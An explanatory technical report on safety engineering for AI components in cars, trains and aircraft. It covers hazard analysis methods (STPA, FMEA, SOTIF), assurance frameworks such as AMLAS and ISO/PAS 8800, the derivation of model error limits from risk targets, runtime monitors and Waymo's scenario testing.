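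STPA also covers accidents in which every part works. In an example from ISO's 2019 document, an algorithm detects a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian, then discards the detection because the person is moving implausibly fast for one. The car needs a separate braking system, with its own sensing and processing, to prevent or soften the collision. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues, 2017) proposes adding STPA to the ISO 26262 analysis to find such causes. STPA cannot replace the ratings, since it has no step for ranking hazards. It also doesn't identify which pedestrians a particular detector will miss. Engineers have to examine the detector and the road together to find that out.

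### ISO 21448: when nothing is broken

ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that the product would be safe if it worked as intended. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) does not rely on this assumption. It covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), defined as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency can be a gap in the specification, such as a missing uncommon road sign, or a technical limit, such as a sensor's range.

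An insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition, a specific circumstance in a driving scenario, activates it. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The insufficiency is the inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever makes that sign look like a vehicle from that position. Someone gets hurt only if there is also a vehicle behind that cannot stop in time. The company can therefore reduce the risk by improving the detector, restricting where the system operates, or limiting the braking.

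To find triggering conditions, engineers ask which scenes would expose each sensor's known weaknesses, and what would go wrong under particular road conditions or foreseeable misuse. ISO lists low sun, which can blind a camera, and heavy woollen coats, which affect ultrasonic sensors. Some towns paint a picture of a running child on the road to slow drivers down, and it can fool a camera too. The suggested remedy is to check the image against radar or against the way the picture moves as the car approaches.

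The standard sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether engineers know about them and whether the product handles them safely:

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | A child crosses in daylight, and tests show that the car brakes | A man in a bear costume crosses, and the car would brake, but nobody has tried it |
| **Unsafe** | A pedestrian crosses against low sun, and tests show that the camera misses people | A pedestrian crosses in circumstances that nobody has considered, and the car would not brake |

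Engineers shrink the known unsafe area by improving the product or restricting its use, which moves scenarios into the known safe area. They shrink the unknown unsafe area by discovering scenarios in it, which then become known and unsafe until someone deals with them. The unknown safe area needs no work. Before release, the company has to argue that both unsafe areas are small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable. Retraining the detector can move scenarios back into the unsafe areas.

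The 2019 version assigns no integrity level to these hazards, although severity, exposure and controllability can influence how much testing they get. Instead, the product's response to a triggering condition has to meet two criteria. The probability of a hazardous event must be below a target, and no situation may cause a particular vehicle to fail systematically. ISO's example is a structure that always makes the car brake too hard. Someone who lives nearby could face the danger every day, even if the fleet as a whole rarely passes the structure.

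The target can take account of how often a triggering condition would lead to harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a company accepts one rear-end crash from false braking per 10 million hours. If another vehicle is close behind a tenth of the time, and its driver fails to stop in a tenth of those cases, the system can brake falsely up to once per 100,000 hours and still meet that limit. By the rule of three, the company then needs 300,000 hours without false braking, rather than 30 million hours without a crash. This reduction in testing depends on false braking being unrelated to traffic. If the shadows of following lorries cause false braking, a vehicle will be close behind in much more than a tenth of cases.

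Translating such a target into a requirement for the detector is harder. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO 21448 for being vague about how to do this, and for requiring extra work to keep two safety frameworks consistent. The first criticism seems more serious. A limit of one false braking per 100,000 hours does not by itself determine how many images the detector may get wrong, since that depends on how many consecutive errors trigger the brakes. ISO is revising the standard, and the new edition was a working draft in July 2026.

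### What AI adds to the list

ISO 21448 explicitly covers insufficiencies of AI algorithms, so analysts have to look for gaps in the training data as well as in the specification. If the data contain few people in wheelchairs, a person in a wheelchair may be a triggering condition. To find such a gap, someone has to compare the data with the people who use the road, because a review of the design documents will not reveal it.

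ISO separates driver misuse into two kinds by its role in an accident. Misuse can directly trigger dangerous behaviour, as when someone switches on a motorway function in a city and the car misses a stop sign. It can also leave nobody to correct the car's errors, as when the driver falls asleep while supervising it. A camera that watches the driver can help with this second kind, but it has limitations too. An accident would then require a driving error, an inattentive driver and a camera that fails to notice, but these may be related. Darkness, for instance, could make the driver sleepy and impair both the camera watching the driver and the one watching the road.

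A driver who has watched the car brake correctly for months has less reason to keep watching, and so may respond more slowly when a rare error occurs. The controllability rating should therefore reflect drivers' behavior after long use rather than that of an alert test driver on the first day.

ISO 21448 does not cover attacks, which fall under a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434. The division is awkward because an attack and an accident can involve the same weakness. For example, a sticker that makes a detector misread a sign is an attack if someone designed it to do that, but a triggering condition if it is an advertisement. The company needs to compare the two analyses, or each team may assume that the other has covered such cases.

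The same model also runs in every car of a fleet, so a bad update can affect all of them at once. Vehicles can also affect each other in ways that an analysis of a single car would not show. ISO's 2019 document describes a line of cars using adaptive cruise control, in which small delays build up until one car cannot brake hard enough and its driver has to intervene.

Effects on the people around a product are also easy to overlook. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviewed 22 research projects on assuring AI and autonomous systems. Only one, on AI for ambulance calls, used a method for studying the wider working environment.

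### The US transport department's scheme

*Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024) sets out a general scheme for the US Department of Transportation, developed with NASA. Its three steps are to identify, assess and mitigate risks, both during design and in operation.

To identify risks, engineers first establish what the AI does and how much control it has. They then classify its role as supporting (such as running an entertainment system), functional (such as predicting traffic for navigation) or safety-critical (such as detecting obstacles). A functional role can still create danger, such as when a bad route leaves a car stranded. Engineers list the causes, hazards and possible harms in a table. For object detection, the example hazards are avoiding objects that do not exist and hitting objects that the system has not seen, which are also the two hazards of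 emergency braking.

Assessment combines probability with severity. Aviation guidance treats the failure rate of conventional software as impossible to quantify, because failures come from design errors. Yu and colleagues note that a learned component has a measurable error rate, which should help in estimating probability. However, many expected hazards come from inputs the developers did not consider in training, and a measured error rate may not cover those.

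For mitigation, the scheme offers two changes to the system around the AI and two to the AI component itself. Applied to emergency braking, they might be:

- **Simplify the environment:** allow the system to work only on motorways, where there are few pedestrians.
- **Reduce the AI's responsibility:** let the detector request only limited braking, or leave the driver in charge.
- **Improve performance:** train the detector on more people in unusual clothing and poor light.
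- **Add redundancy:** check the detector's output with a different kind of sensor or algorithm.

The first two can defeat the purpose of the product, since a pedestrian braking system is of little use if it has to avoid pedestrians. Redundancy helps only if the parts fail in different circumstances, and the paper warns that several models may share an error because of poor training. This is the same problem as a branch left out of the fault tree. The scheme is an introduction and sets no thresholds or method of analysis. It is useful mainly because it directs engineers to changes outside the model before they try to perfect the model.

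### Do the methods find the same hazards?

Sulaman and colleagues applied both FMEA and STPA to their collision avoidance system. FMEA produced 21 hazards and STPA 22, which made 30 distinct hazards in the combined list. Both methods found 11 of these, STPA alone found 11 and FMEA alone found 8. (The article's text gives 13 as shared, because two of the STPA hazards each match two FMEA entries.)

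Braking without need appeared three times in the STPA list and never in the FMEA list. This fits STPA, in which analysts consider what happens if the controller gives a command at the wrong moment. The STPA list omitted an attacker posing as a measuring device and faults in switching between manual and automatic braking, both of which the FMEA list included. On this evidence, a company that used FMEA alone could have missed braking without need, which is half of the emergency-braking example.

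The comparison has weaknesses. A different person applied each method, so the differences in results may reflect the analysts rather than the methods. The matching of hazards between the two lists is also debatable. The paper counts "erroneous radar and camera" in one list and incorrect input from object detection in the other as separate hazards, although they look much the same. Neither analyst found any hazard from human error, which is a striking omission because the driver and the system both control the brakes.

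In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016) had 21 students apply fault trees, FMEA and STPA to train doors, anti-lock brakes and a traffic collision avoidance system. STPA covered more kinds of software safety requirement but took beginners longer. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun and Li, 2021) compares the four methods on automatic emergency braking and discusses combining them. Combining them seems right, though a longer list of what could go wrong is not necessarily better. A more convincing experiment would give teams the design of a product that later had accidents and test which method led them to the causes.

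### Hazards nobody has thought of

All these methods depend on what analysts can imagine. STPA prompts them to ask whether braking could come too late, but they still have to think of specific cases, such as a skateboarder. Yu and colleagues state that there is currently no way to be confident that an analysis has found every potential hazard.

People searching independently find more hazards between them, and the overlap in their findings gives a rough estimate of how many they all missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by making two catches and counting the animals that appear in both. In the collision avoidance study, STPA found 22 of the 30 known hazards, FMEA found 19, and both found 11. If the searches were independent and every hazard equally easy to find, the total would be about 22 × 19 ÷ 11 = 38, so both methods would have missed about eight. The real number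 is probably higher, because a hazard that one engineer finds hard to imagine is usually hard for another. Teams that include drivers, maintenance staff and disabled road users should have fewer shared blind spots than teams of software engineers.

Computers can also propose scenarios. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a system in which AI arranges obstacles in a simulator and flags any layout that makes the navigation software breach a safety limit. Engineers then treat the scenario as known and unsafe. This can reveal combinations that no person would have tried, but only combinations of elements the simulator contains, so a simulator without skateboards will not produce scenarios with skateboarders.

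Engineers can also use test driving to estimate how often new kinds of surprise will turn up. Suppose that they record 400 surprises in a million miles and sort them into 60 kinds, 20 of which occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, puts the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind at 20 ÷ 400, or 5%. At one surprise every 2,500 miles, the fleet would meet a new kind about every 50,000 miles. A company could set a minimum distance between new kinds as an acceptance criterion. However, the estimate holds only for similar roads and the same software, and it does not show how dangerous the next surprise will be. It also leaves out anything that nobody noticed, such as a pedestrian whom the detector missed but who was never in the car's path.

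After release, incidents and near misses can reveal hazards that the analysts overlooked. ISO 21448 requires companies to monitor the product in the field. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), this can include checking whether the estimate of residual risk at release was accurate. The findings are useful only if someone updates the analysis. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 16 specialists, 13 of them from automotive companies, and concluded that risk assessments lag behind changes to AI perception systems. They quote only one engineer on this point, so it is unclear how common the problem is. Where it occurs, a company may be testing its latest detector against hazards its engineers listed for an earlier one.

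## Assuring a learned component

Hazard analysis gives engineers a list of errors that a learned component must not make. They then need testable requirements for the component and evidence that it meets them. AMLAS, the University of York method that SMIRK's developers followed, divides this work into six stages. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the stages using the example of a car that has to recognise stop signs.

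### The six stages of AMLAS

| Stage | What the team does | What the stage produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Decides which of the car's safety requirements depend on the component, and where the component will work | Safety requirements that would apply to the component whatever technology it used |
| 2. Requirements | Turns those into measurable limits on a model's performance and robustness | Machine learning requirements, and a check that they preserve the original meaning |
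| 3. Data | Specifies, collects and checks the images | Data requirements with reasons, three separate data sets, and a log of how the team made them |
| 4. Training | Trains candidate models and chooses one | The model, a log of design decisions, and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Tests the model on images that its developers have not seen | Test results, and sometimes mathematical proofs |
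| 6. Deployment | Installs the model on the car's own hardware and plans how to monitor it | A log of assumptions, and integration test results |

Each stage also adds part of the argument in the component's safety case. Teams usually go through the stages more than once. If verification shows that the detector fails in fog, for example, they may have to change the requirements or collect more data.

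The numbers in the example start from how many stop signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles, which the team could base on the record of a careful and competent driver. The number of signs the car will pass on such a journey then gives the acceptable chance of missing any one of them. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so the team works out how many detections the car needs before it responds, and how far away the sign must be for a comfortable stop. This leads to three requirements on the detector:

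- It detects a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- It reports a stop sign that does not exist in less than 1% of frames.
- It places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

At ten frames a second, the 1% limit would allow a false stop sign every ten seconds on average. The requirement therefore makes sense only if the software that decides whether to brake ignores isolated detections.

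In the second stage, the team replaces the three requirements with one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector reports. The score averages precision over all levels of recall and counts a detection only if its box overlaps the labelled box closely enough. A detector that never raises a false alarm but can find only 90% of stop signs would score 0.90 and meet the new requirement, while missing twice as many signs as the original 95% requirement allows.

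Paterson and colleagues expect the team to show that the score satisfies all three original requirements, but they describe the check only for position. When they later choose between trained models, they compare missed signs and false signs separately, and it would be safer to keep the two separate throughout.

Developers train on one of the three data sets and use another for internal tests. Other people collect the third, the verification data, looking for realistic images likely to defeat the detector, such as a half-hidden sign in fog at dusk. Some teams can also prove mathematically that small changes to an image will not change the model's result. These proofs do not yet scale to the large networks in many industrial products, and the small pixel changes they cover may not correspond to anything that happens on a road.

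A verified model can change when the team installs it. A car's computer may need a compressed version that stores the weights less precisely, so the team has to repeat the verification tests on the real hardware. Hazards that nobody identified during design can also emerge in use. For example, the model in a system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the tissue. The discovery of this hazard led to a review of the hazard analysis.

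Teams have also applied AMLAS to a system that recommends drug doses for sepsis and to one that detects wildfires. These cases show that people can follow the method in quite different fields, but not that the resulting products are safer. Paterson and colleagues still regard setting precise metrics for the safety requirements as an open problem.

### The same detector under ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 car specification on AI, requires much the same work as AMLAS. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), an example published by Britain's standards body, BSI, applies the specification to a stop-sign detector. Hawkins also co-wrote AMLAS, so the similarity between the two is not independent support for either.

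The specification requires the team to produce an input definition, safety requirements, a data specification, a safety analysis of the data, and verification and validation reports. The team must also tell the vehicle's developers about any conditions in which the detector fails its requirements. A learned component rarely performs equally well everywhere, and developers who know where it fails can restrict where the car drives or add another sensor.

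Hawkins's example shows how much judgement it takes to decide that data are good enough. The car will drive in Britain, but the roughly 52,000 images come from German roads and show 43 classes of sign. The team removes signs that Britain does not use, and accepts images from a different camera because its performance is comparable and its resolution identical. The team must also have equal numbers of images for each sign. Warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife are too rare, so the team merges them into one class. This meets the requirement, but the detector no longer distinguishes between those signs, so someone should confirm that the car can safely respond to all of them in the same way.

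The hardest rule to satisfy is that the data must represent every viable combination of conditions. The example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign, which makes 1,728 combinations. If the team spread 52,000 images evenly over all of these and over 43 classes, there would be less than one image per combination in each class. If only a tenth of the combinations can occur, there would still be only about seven. The team finds too few images of heavy rain and adds synthetic ones, some made with generative AI.

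In the fog test, the chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5 on an artificial scale. The team still has to establish what visibility on a real road that haze level represents. Until it does, nobody can tell whether the car should stop driving itself at a visibility of 200 metres or 50.

### The aviation standard

Aviation does not yet have an equivalent standard. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on one, ED-324/ARP6983, since 2019. The committee's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) gave June 2026 as the target date and recorded about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, October 2026) lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives the same date. EUROCAE expects the supporting documents, including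 use cases, in June 2027.

The first edition will apply only to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It will also exclude the most critical functions. Aviation grades the rigour of development from level A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to level E, and the draft goes no higher than level C. An aircraft manufacturer could use it for some warning systems, but not for a network that flies the aircraft. This limit is cautious, and it leaves open what evidence would be enough at level A.

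European regulation is also unfinished. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the EU's aviation safety agency is moving toward requirements for particular domains. According to Tan, the third issue of the agency's guidance on machine learning was still a proposal after a consultation from June to August 2026.

The committee's presentation describes safety in machine learning as the same as performance at set thresholds. Paterson and colleagues argue that a safety claim differs from a performance claim because safety depends on the surrounding system. The disagreement matters less if the thresholds are derived from the risk to the aircraft or car, but few published examples show how to do this.

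### From a risk target to a model requirement

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through such a derivation at NASA's Ames Research Center. The system warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign. A network examines images from a forward-facing camera, and conventional software decides whether it has found a sign. The derivation goes as follows:

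1. **Severity.** A failed warning counts as minor because the pilots are also looking for signs. Aviation guidance allows minor failures up to once per 1,000 flight hours.
2. **The network's share.** A fault tree leaves 4 missed signs per 10,000 flights for the learned part. An average flight passes two such signs, so Pai halves this to 2 in 10,000 for each taxi operation.
3. **Time.** At 30 knots, the aircraft needs about 46 metres for the pilots to react and 20 to brake. The system must detect the sign from at most 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds. The network processes 12 images in the detection window.
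4. **Confirmation.** The software reports a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images, so the system fails if the network misses it in 7 or more.
5. **Miss rate.** If the network misses the sign in each image with probability *p*, independently of the other images, the probability of failure is the sum of C(12, *i*) *p*^*i* (1 − *p*)^(12−*i*) for *i* from 7 to 12. This reaches 2 in 10,000 when *p* is about 12.4%. Pai sets the limit at 10% to leave a margin.

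Even if the network misses one image in ten, the formula gives only about 5 missed signs in 100,000. The allowable miss rate also depends on how many detections the software requires to confirm a sign. The network could miss a little under a tenth of the images if the software required 7 detections, and a little over a sixth if it required 5. Requiring fewer detections would make false warnings more likely. Pai's requirements don't account for false warnings, and he acknowledges that this makes them too optimistic.

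To check the 10% limit, the team needs an estimate accurate enough to distinguish 10% from 12.4%. Pai chooses a tolerance of 1.2 percentage points, half the difference, and accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance that the estimate is off by more than that. A standard formula, ln(2/0.001) ÷ (2 × 0.012²), gives a requirement of 26,393 independent samples. He notes that this is pessimistic, because the formula makes no assumption about how the data are distributed.

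### When errors come together

The formula treats misses as independent, but Pai acknowledges that successive images are not. If glare hides a sign in one image, it will probably hide it in the next. The consequences for an aircraft passing 100,000 signs are easy to calculate:

| Pattern of misses | Images missed | Signs missed per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Each image has an independent 10% chance of a miss | 10% | 5 |
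| The same, but glare hides the sign throughout one approach in 1,000 | 10.1% | 105 |
| The network misses every image on one approach in ten, and none on the others | 10% | 10,000 |

The allowance is 20. The glare case reaches five times that, although the network's accuracy has barely changed. In the last case, the system misses 2,000 times as many signs as the formula predicts, even though the network meets the 10% limit.

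Pai argues that he assumes errors are independent only to set the requirements, and that engineers must verify them with realistic sequences of images. That makes the method usable, but it also means that meeting the 10% limit is not enough. His requirements also include the original limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000, which a network with persistent errors would fail. Another requirement limits misses to 18.7% of a set of 12 images. This would catch persistent errors, but even a network with independent errors at the permitted 10% rate would exceed the limit in about 11% of sets, so it cannot sensibly apply to every set.

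The simplest remedy is to count signs instead of images. By the rule of three, 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign would show with 95% confidence that the system meets its target. That is fewer than the 26,393 samples, though a system that misses only 5 signs in 100,000 would have slightly less than an even chance of completing them all without a miss. The approaches also have to differ in weather, light and airport, because repeated passes by the same sign in the same conditions would not be independent.

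An overall figure can also hide a weakness in particular conditions. If a pedestrian detector misses 1% of people in clear weather and 20% in heavy rain, and it rains heavily 5% of the time, its overall miss rate is 1.95%, which would pass a 2% limit. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes keeping a separate estimate for each combination of conditions, such as rain, wind and time of day. Each estimate has a measure of uncertainty, normally 2/(*n* + 2) after *n* observations of success or failure. The uncertainty is 0.02% after 9,998 observations in clear daylight, but 10% after 18 on rainy nights.

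Herd and colleagues tried this on a detector trained on a large set of driving images. The separate estimates revealed weak spots and gaps in the data that a single failure rate had hidden. A company could collect the observations by running a new detector in shadow mode, where it processes real scenes without controlling the car. However, the method treats observations within each set of conditions as interchangeable, so 300 frames of one pedestrian in the rain should not count as 300 observations.

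### A driverless regional train

The German research project safe.trAIn tried to build a complete safety argument for a system that detects obstacles ahead of a driverless regional train. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, explain that existing railway standards do not cover the development of learned models. They found AMLAS too general for their purpose because it does not start from the known weaknesses of AI. They also point out that nobody could tell whether SMIRK's huge argument was complete.

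The project therefore started from a list of 22 "AI safety concerns", known problems with AI that could make a system less safe. It argues that the obstacle detector is safe enough if the team has dealt sufficiently with each one. The table groups the concerns by the kind of evidence the project found.

| Evidence | Concerns |
|---|---|
| A structured process for specifying where the train operates | Inadequate specification of the ODD |
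| Measurements of the data | Discriminative bias; inaccurate labels; insufficient representation; inappropriate splitting of data |
| Measurements of the model | Over- and underfitting; lack of explainability; lack of robustness |
| Reviews and documents | Inadequate planning of performance requirements; insufficient documentation; untrustworthy data sources; missing understanding of the data; poor design choices; inappropriate transparency to stakeholders |
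| Established engineering practice and tests on real hardware or tracks | Integration issues; AI-related hardware issues; operational data issues |
| None that was sufficient | Problems with synthetic data; unreliability in corner cases; uncertainty; data drift |
| None needed, in the project's view | Concept drift |

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) shows how the team turns a broad concern into something it can check. One of the train's networks marks which pixels of an image belong to the track. Its labels would be inconsistent if one annotator marked only the metal rails and another marked everything between them. The team therefore tests annotators on written guidelines and has people review a set percentage of the labels. It also trains one copy of the model on accurate labels and another on deliberately inaccurate ones to see how much the errors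 matter.

Schnitzer and colleagues leave the percentage and the permitted difference in performance as symbols. A team of railway, safety and AI specialists has to choose the values, because it may be impossible to calculate how a labelling error affects the train's safety. This is reasonable, but another team could choose values that are easier to meet and reach the opposite verdict. Pai links a limit on the model to an accident rate, but this method does not.

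The project left four concerns unresolved that matter a great deal for a driverless train. It could not show that synthetic images were close enough to real ones. It lacked a reliable way to find corner cases or to recognise scenes unlike the training data. It did not work on uncertainty, and it had not applied the available methods for detecting data drift, a change over time in what the cameras see. Concept drift, a change in what counts as the right answer, seemed irrelevant because the human form will not change during the life of a train.

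The synthetic data problem also weakens the robustness result higher in the table. Real images of bad weather are scarce, so Schnitzer and colleagues test robustness by altering real photographs, for instance by changing their brightness. They acknowledge that someone must justify treating the altered images as real. Until the team does so, the evidence of robustness is incomplete.

Zeller and Schnitzer accept that the list may be incomplete too. Dealing with every known weakness of AI would still not prove that the train detects enough obstacles. The project's main achievement is to identify precisely which evidence is missing. Its results do not yet support running a train without a driver.

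### Runtime monitors

Some of the missing evidence concerns operation after release, when a runtime monitor has to detect that the train or car has encountered something its developers did not expect. The easiest monitors to build check input quality. In the BSI example, conventional software checks images before they reach the detector and rejects any that are too dark or noisy, or that show signs of camera damage. Engineers can verify this software in the usual way.

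A clear image of something unfamiliar is harder to recognise. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses traffic signs to separate three cases. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign lies inside it, but the training data may include too few examples. A third sign may appear often enough in the data, but the model fails to learn it because of how the developers set up the training. A monitor that only compares new images with the training data could miss the third case, since the sign would look familiar.

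Other monitors use the model's uncertainty. Some uncertainty comes from the scene, as when fog makes a distant shape ambiguous, and some comes from having few similar scenes in the training data. Developers can train several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. They can also have a model give no answer when its confidence is low. Tan describes statistical methods for setting the confidence threshold so that the error rate among the answers given stays below a target. The guarantee holds only if the inputs in service resemble those used to set the threshold, so it is weakest for unfamiliar scenes, where a monitor is most needed.

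Monitors that flag unfamiliar input also make mistakes. A measured error rate applies only to the kinds of unfamiliar input that the testers tried, so a company cannot simply take the rate from a published benchmark. Suppose that one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and that a monitor catches 90% of these but also raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary scenes. In a million scenes, it will catch 90 of the 100 unfamiliar ones, miss 10 and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so more than 99% of its alarms will be false.

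Whether such a monitor improves safety depends on what the car does after an alarm. If one unfamiliar scene in 100 would otherwise lead to a crash, the monitor prevents 0.9 crashes per million scenes but makes the car stop about 10,000 times. If one stop in 11,000 causes a crash, for example because a lorry is following closely, the benefit disappears. Stopping may be safe enough in a quiet street but not in a motorway lane. A driverless train that stops unnecessarily can block a line, and hard braking can throw standing passengers to the floor.

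Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the system wait for several alarms in a row, but this delays its response. It also works poorly if the false alarms persist, as they would if the monitor did not recognise a new road surface. As in the earlier calculation about missed signs, the company can learn little from a false alarm rate per image unless it also knows how the alarms cluster. The acceptance criterion should cover both unnecessary stops per hour and the share of unfamiliar scenes that the monitor misses.

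After an alarm, another part of the product has to take over. Paterson and colleagues suggest switching to a different component or a different mode of operation. In a car, this could be a simple conventional program that brakes whenever radar reports a solid object ahead. It would drive poorly, but engineers could verify it much more thoroughly than a neural network. The backup has to work without the part that failed, because if it gets its list of obstacles from the detector, it will miss any pedestrian the detector missed.

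The backup also needs enough time. In Pai's example, the aircraft has 19 metres to spare between the point where it first detects the sign and the last point at which the pilots can react and stop. If the monitor took two seconds to flag the network as unreliable, the aircraft would travel 31 metres and pass that last point. The calculation should therefore include the monitor's delay along with reaction time and braking distance.

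### End-to-end and bought-in models

All the methods so far assume that the product contains a learned component with a task of its own, such as finding stop signs. An end-to-end driving model turns camera images into a planned path, or directly into steering and braking, and the company trains it as a whole. Engineers cannot apply the requirement to detect a sign in 95% of frames, because no part of the model has to report signs. They can still test whether the car stops, but if it does not, they may be unable to tell whether the model missed the sign, misjudged the distance or copied human drivers who roll through junctions.

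Current standards offer little help with large language models or with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. AMLAS concentrates on models that learn from labelled data, and Paterson and colleagues say it is not primarily meant for large language models. The first edition of the aviation standard will exclude reinforcement learning. EUROCAE expects an analysis in June 2027 of what covering it would require.

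A company that buys a general-purpose model can define its role, set requirements, test it and monitor it, but the supplier holds the training data and the record of design decisions that AMLAS expects in its third and fourth stages. If the supplier trained the model on a large part of the internet, the company may not know whether its test images were in the training data. The York example has a mild form of this problem. To save money, the developers start from a network trained for an autonomous truck, reasoning that the road scenes are similar. An assessor would also want to know what data the original network was trained on.

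The supplier may also replace the model with a new version. Tan points out that a statistical guarantee applies only to the version that was tested, so the company must repeat the testing after a material change. A contract that lets the company keep an old version and requires the supplier to give notice of changes may therefore matter as much for safety as a good test score.

One response is to check each of the AI model's outputs instead of trying to establish that the model is trustworthy. In Tan's case study, AI wrote a program that generated the shape of an aircraft wing spar, and conventional software applied 23 fixed checks to the result before engineers used it. The calculated stresses later looked favourable, but the model of the spar had not met the accuracy test set in advance, so Tan referred the decision to engineering judgement instead of recording a pass. This was a single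 study in which Tan also did the reviewing, but it shows how a company can use an AI model whose development it cannot examine.

This approach suits driving less well. Software can check that a planned path stays on the road, obeys the speed limit and avoids every known object, but not that it avoids a pedestrian the model missed. Using a second AI model to check the first may not help much. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors, even between accurate models from different suppliers. The study did not cover driving models, but they may also share data, training methods and blind spots.

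Some companies keep parts of an end-to-end system open to inspection. In 2025, Waymo described a driving model trained end to end that also outputs objects and road features in a form other software can read. A separate layer on the vehicle checks the planned path. Nvidia has described running a conventional driving system alongside an end-to-end model, with a safety evaluator that selects between them.

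These designs let engineers reuse many of the methods for separate components. Engineers can measure how often the model reports a pedestrian, look for clusters of misses and, after a crash, find which part of the system to correct. But a readable output is useful evidence only if the car's behaviour depends on it. A model could list a pedestrian correctly but plan the car's path from other internal information that leaves the pedestrian out. Engineers should test this, for instance by removing the pedestrian from a simulated scene and checking that both the list and the path change. An onboard check is also much stronger if it has its own sensors, for the same reason a backup needs them.

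The argument for relying on whole-system evidence is that the vehicle's behaviour determines whether people are hurt, and component scores can be a poor guide to that behaviour. The stop-sign score of 0.90 and the 10% miss rate both show how a component can pass its test while the system fails. Dividing a system into parts can also discard information that an end-to-end model could use, such as a pedestrian's glance towards the road. If a fleet has far fewer crashes than careful drivers do on the same roads, it would be strange to call it less safe because engineers cannot inspect intermediate outputs such as a list of detected objects.

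This argument is strongest once the fleet has driven many miles with the same software. Test driving before release cannot cover enough miles to show much about deaths, so most of the company's confidence has to come from other evidence. Tests of intermediate outputs and independent checks are among the few sources, so a company that gives them up needs equally convincing evidence in their place, both before release and after every retraining.

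## Evidence from scenarios, simulation and the road

A company has to predict how its vehicle will behave in traffic before releasing it, largely through scenario tests and simulations. After release, it can count crashes and compare them with human drivers' crashes. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes a detailed count. On its safety data page, Waymo calls this record retrospective and says it uses other methods to decide whether a new version is ready.

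### Choosing scenarios

A scenario is a short sequence of events in traffic, such as a cyclist riding out from behind a parked van while the car approaches at 25 mph. Changing the speed, the distance or the light makes a new scenario, so nobody can test them all. Testers have to choose which ones to test and explain why that selection is good enough.

Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, describe how Waymo does this for conflicts that another road user starts, such as a driver running a red light. Waymo had already outlined the approach in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). The tests leave out sensor failures and other faults, which the company examines separately. Engineers build the selection in five steps:

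1. They list combinations of road users, positions and manoeuvres, and remove those that cannot occur in the ODD or cannot lead to a conflict.
2. They check the list against police crash records and videos of human crashes and near misses.
3. They add complications, such as low sun, a steep hill or a vehicle that blocks the view.
4. They stage many of the scenarios on a test track and record the sensor data. In simulation, they can then change speeds and positions to make the conflict more urgent. They create the most dangerous scenarios entirely in the simulator.
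5. They compare the selection with conflicts from road testing and add any that are missing.

When Waymo prepared to move from suburban Chandler, Arizona, to San Francisco and central Phoenix, its test vehicles encountered eight to nine times as many pedestrians. Its engineers added scenarios in which someone breaks away from a crowd, a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crosswalk, or a person jumps from the back of a delivery truck.

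The engineers avoid adding many scenarios that are very easy or impossible. Any attentive driver can stop for a pedestrian who steps out 100 metres ahead, and nobody can stop if the distance is two metres, so neither case separates a good driver from a mediocre one. To check that the selected scenarios do separate them, they make a simulated human driver react faster or slower and test whether the number of collisions changes significantly. If it doesn't, they add scenarios.

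This makes the comparison efficient, but automated vehicles can fail at things that people find easy, like avoiding the parked fire engine in the earlier example. Kusano and colleagues rely on other methods to find such failures, including hazard analysis and simulations based on large amounts of recorded driving.

### The attentive driver as a benchmark

Waymo's simulated human driver, called NIEON ("non-impaired with eyes on the conflict"), is sober and looking at the danger when it arises. Its response time is a fixed delay plus a multiple of the time the surprising event takes to unfold. Waymo fitted the delay and the multiple to recordings of real drivers. The test then simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and uses whichever turns out best, whereas a real driver has to choose without knowing the outcome.

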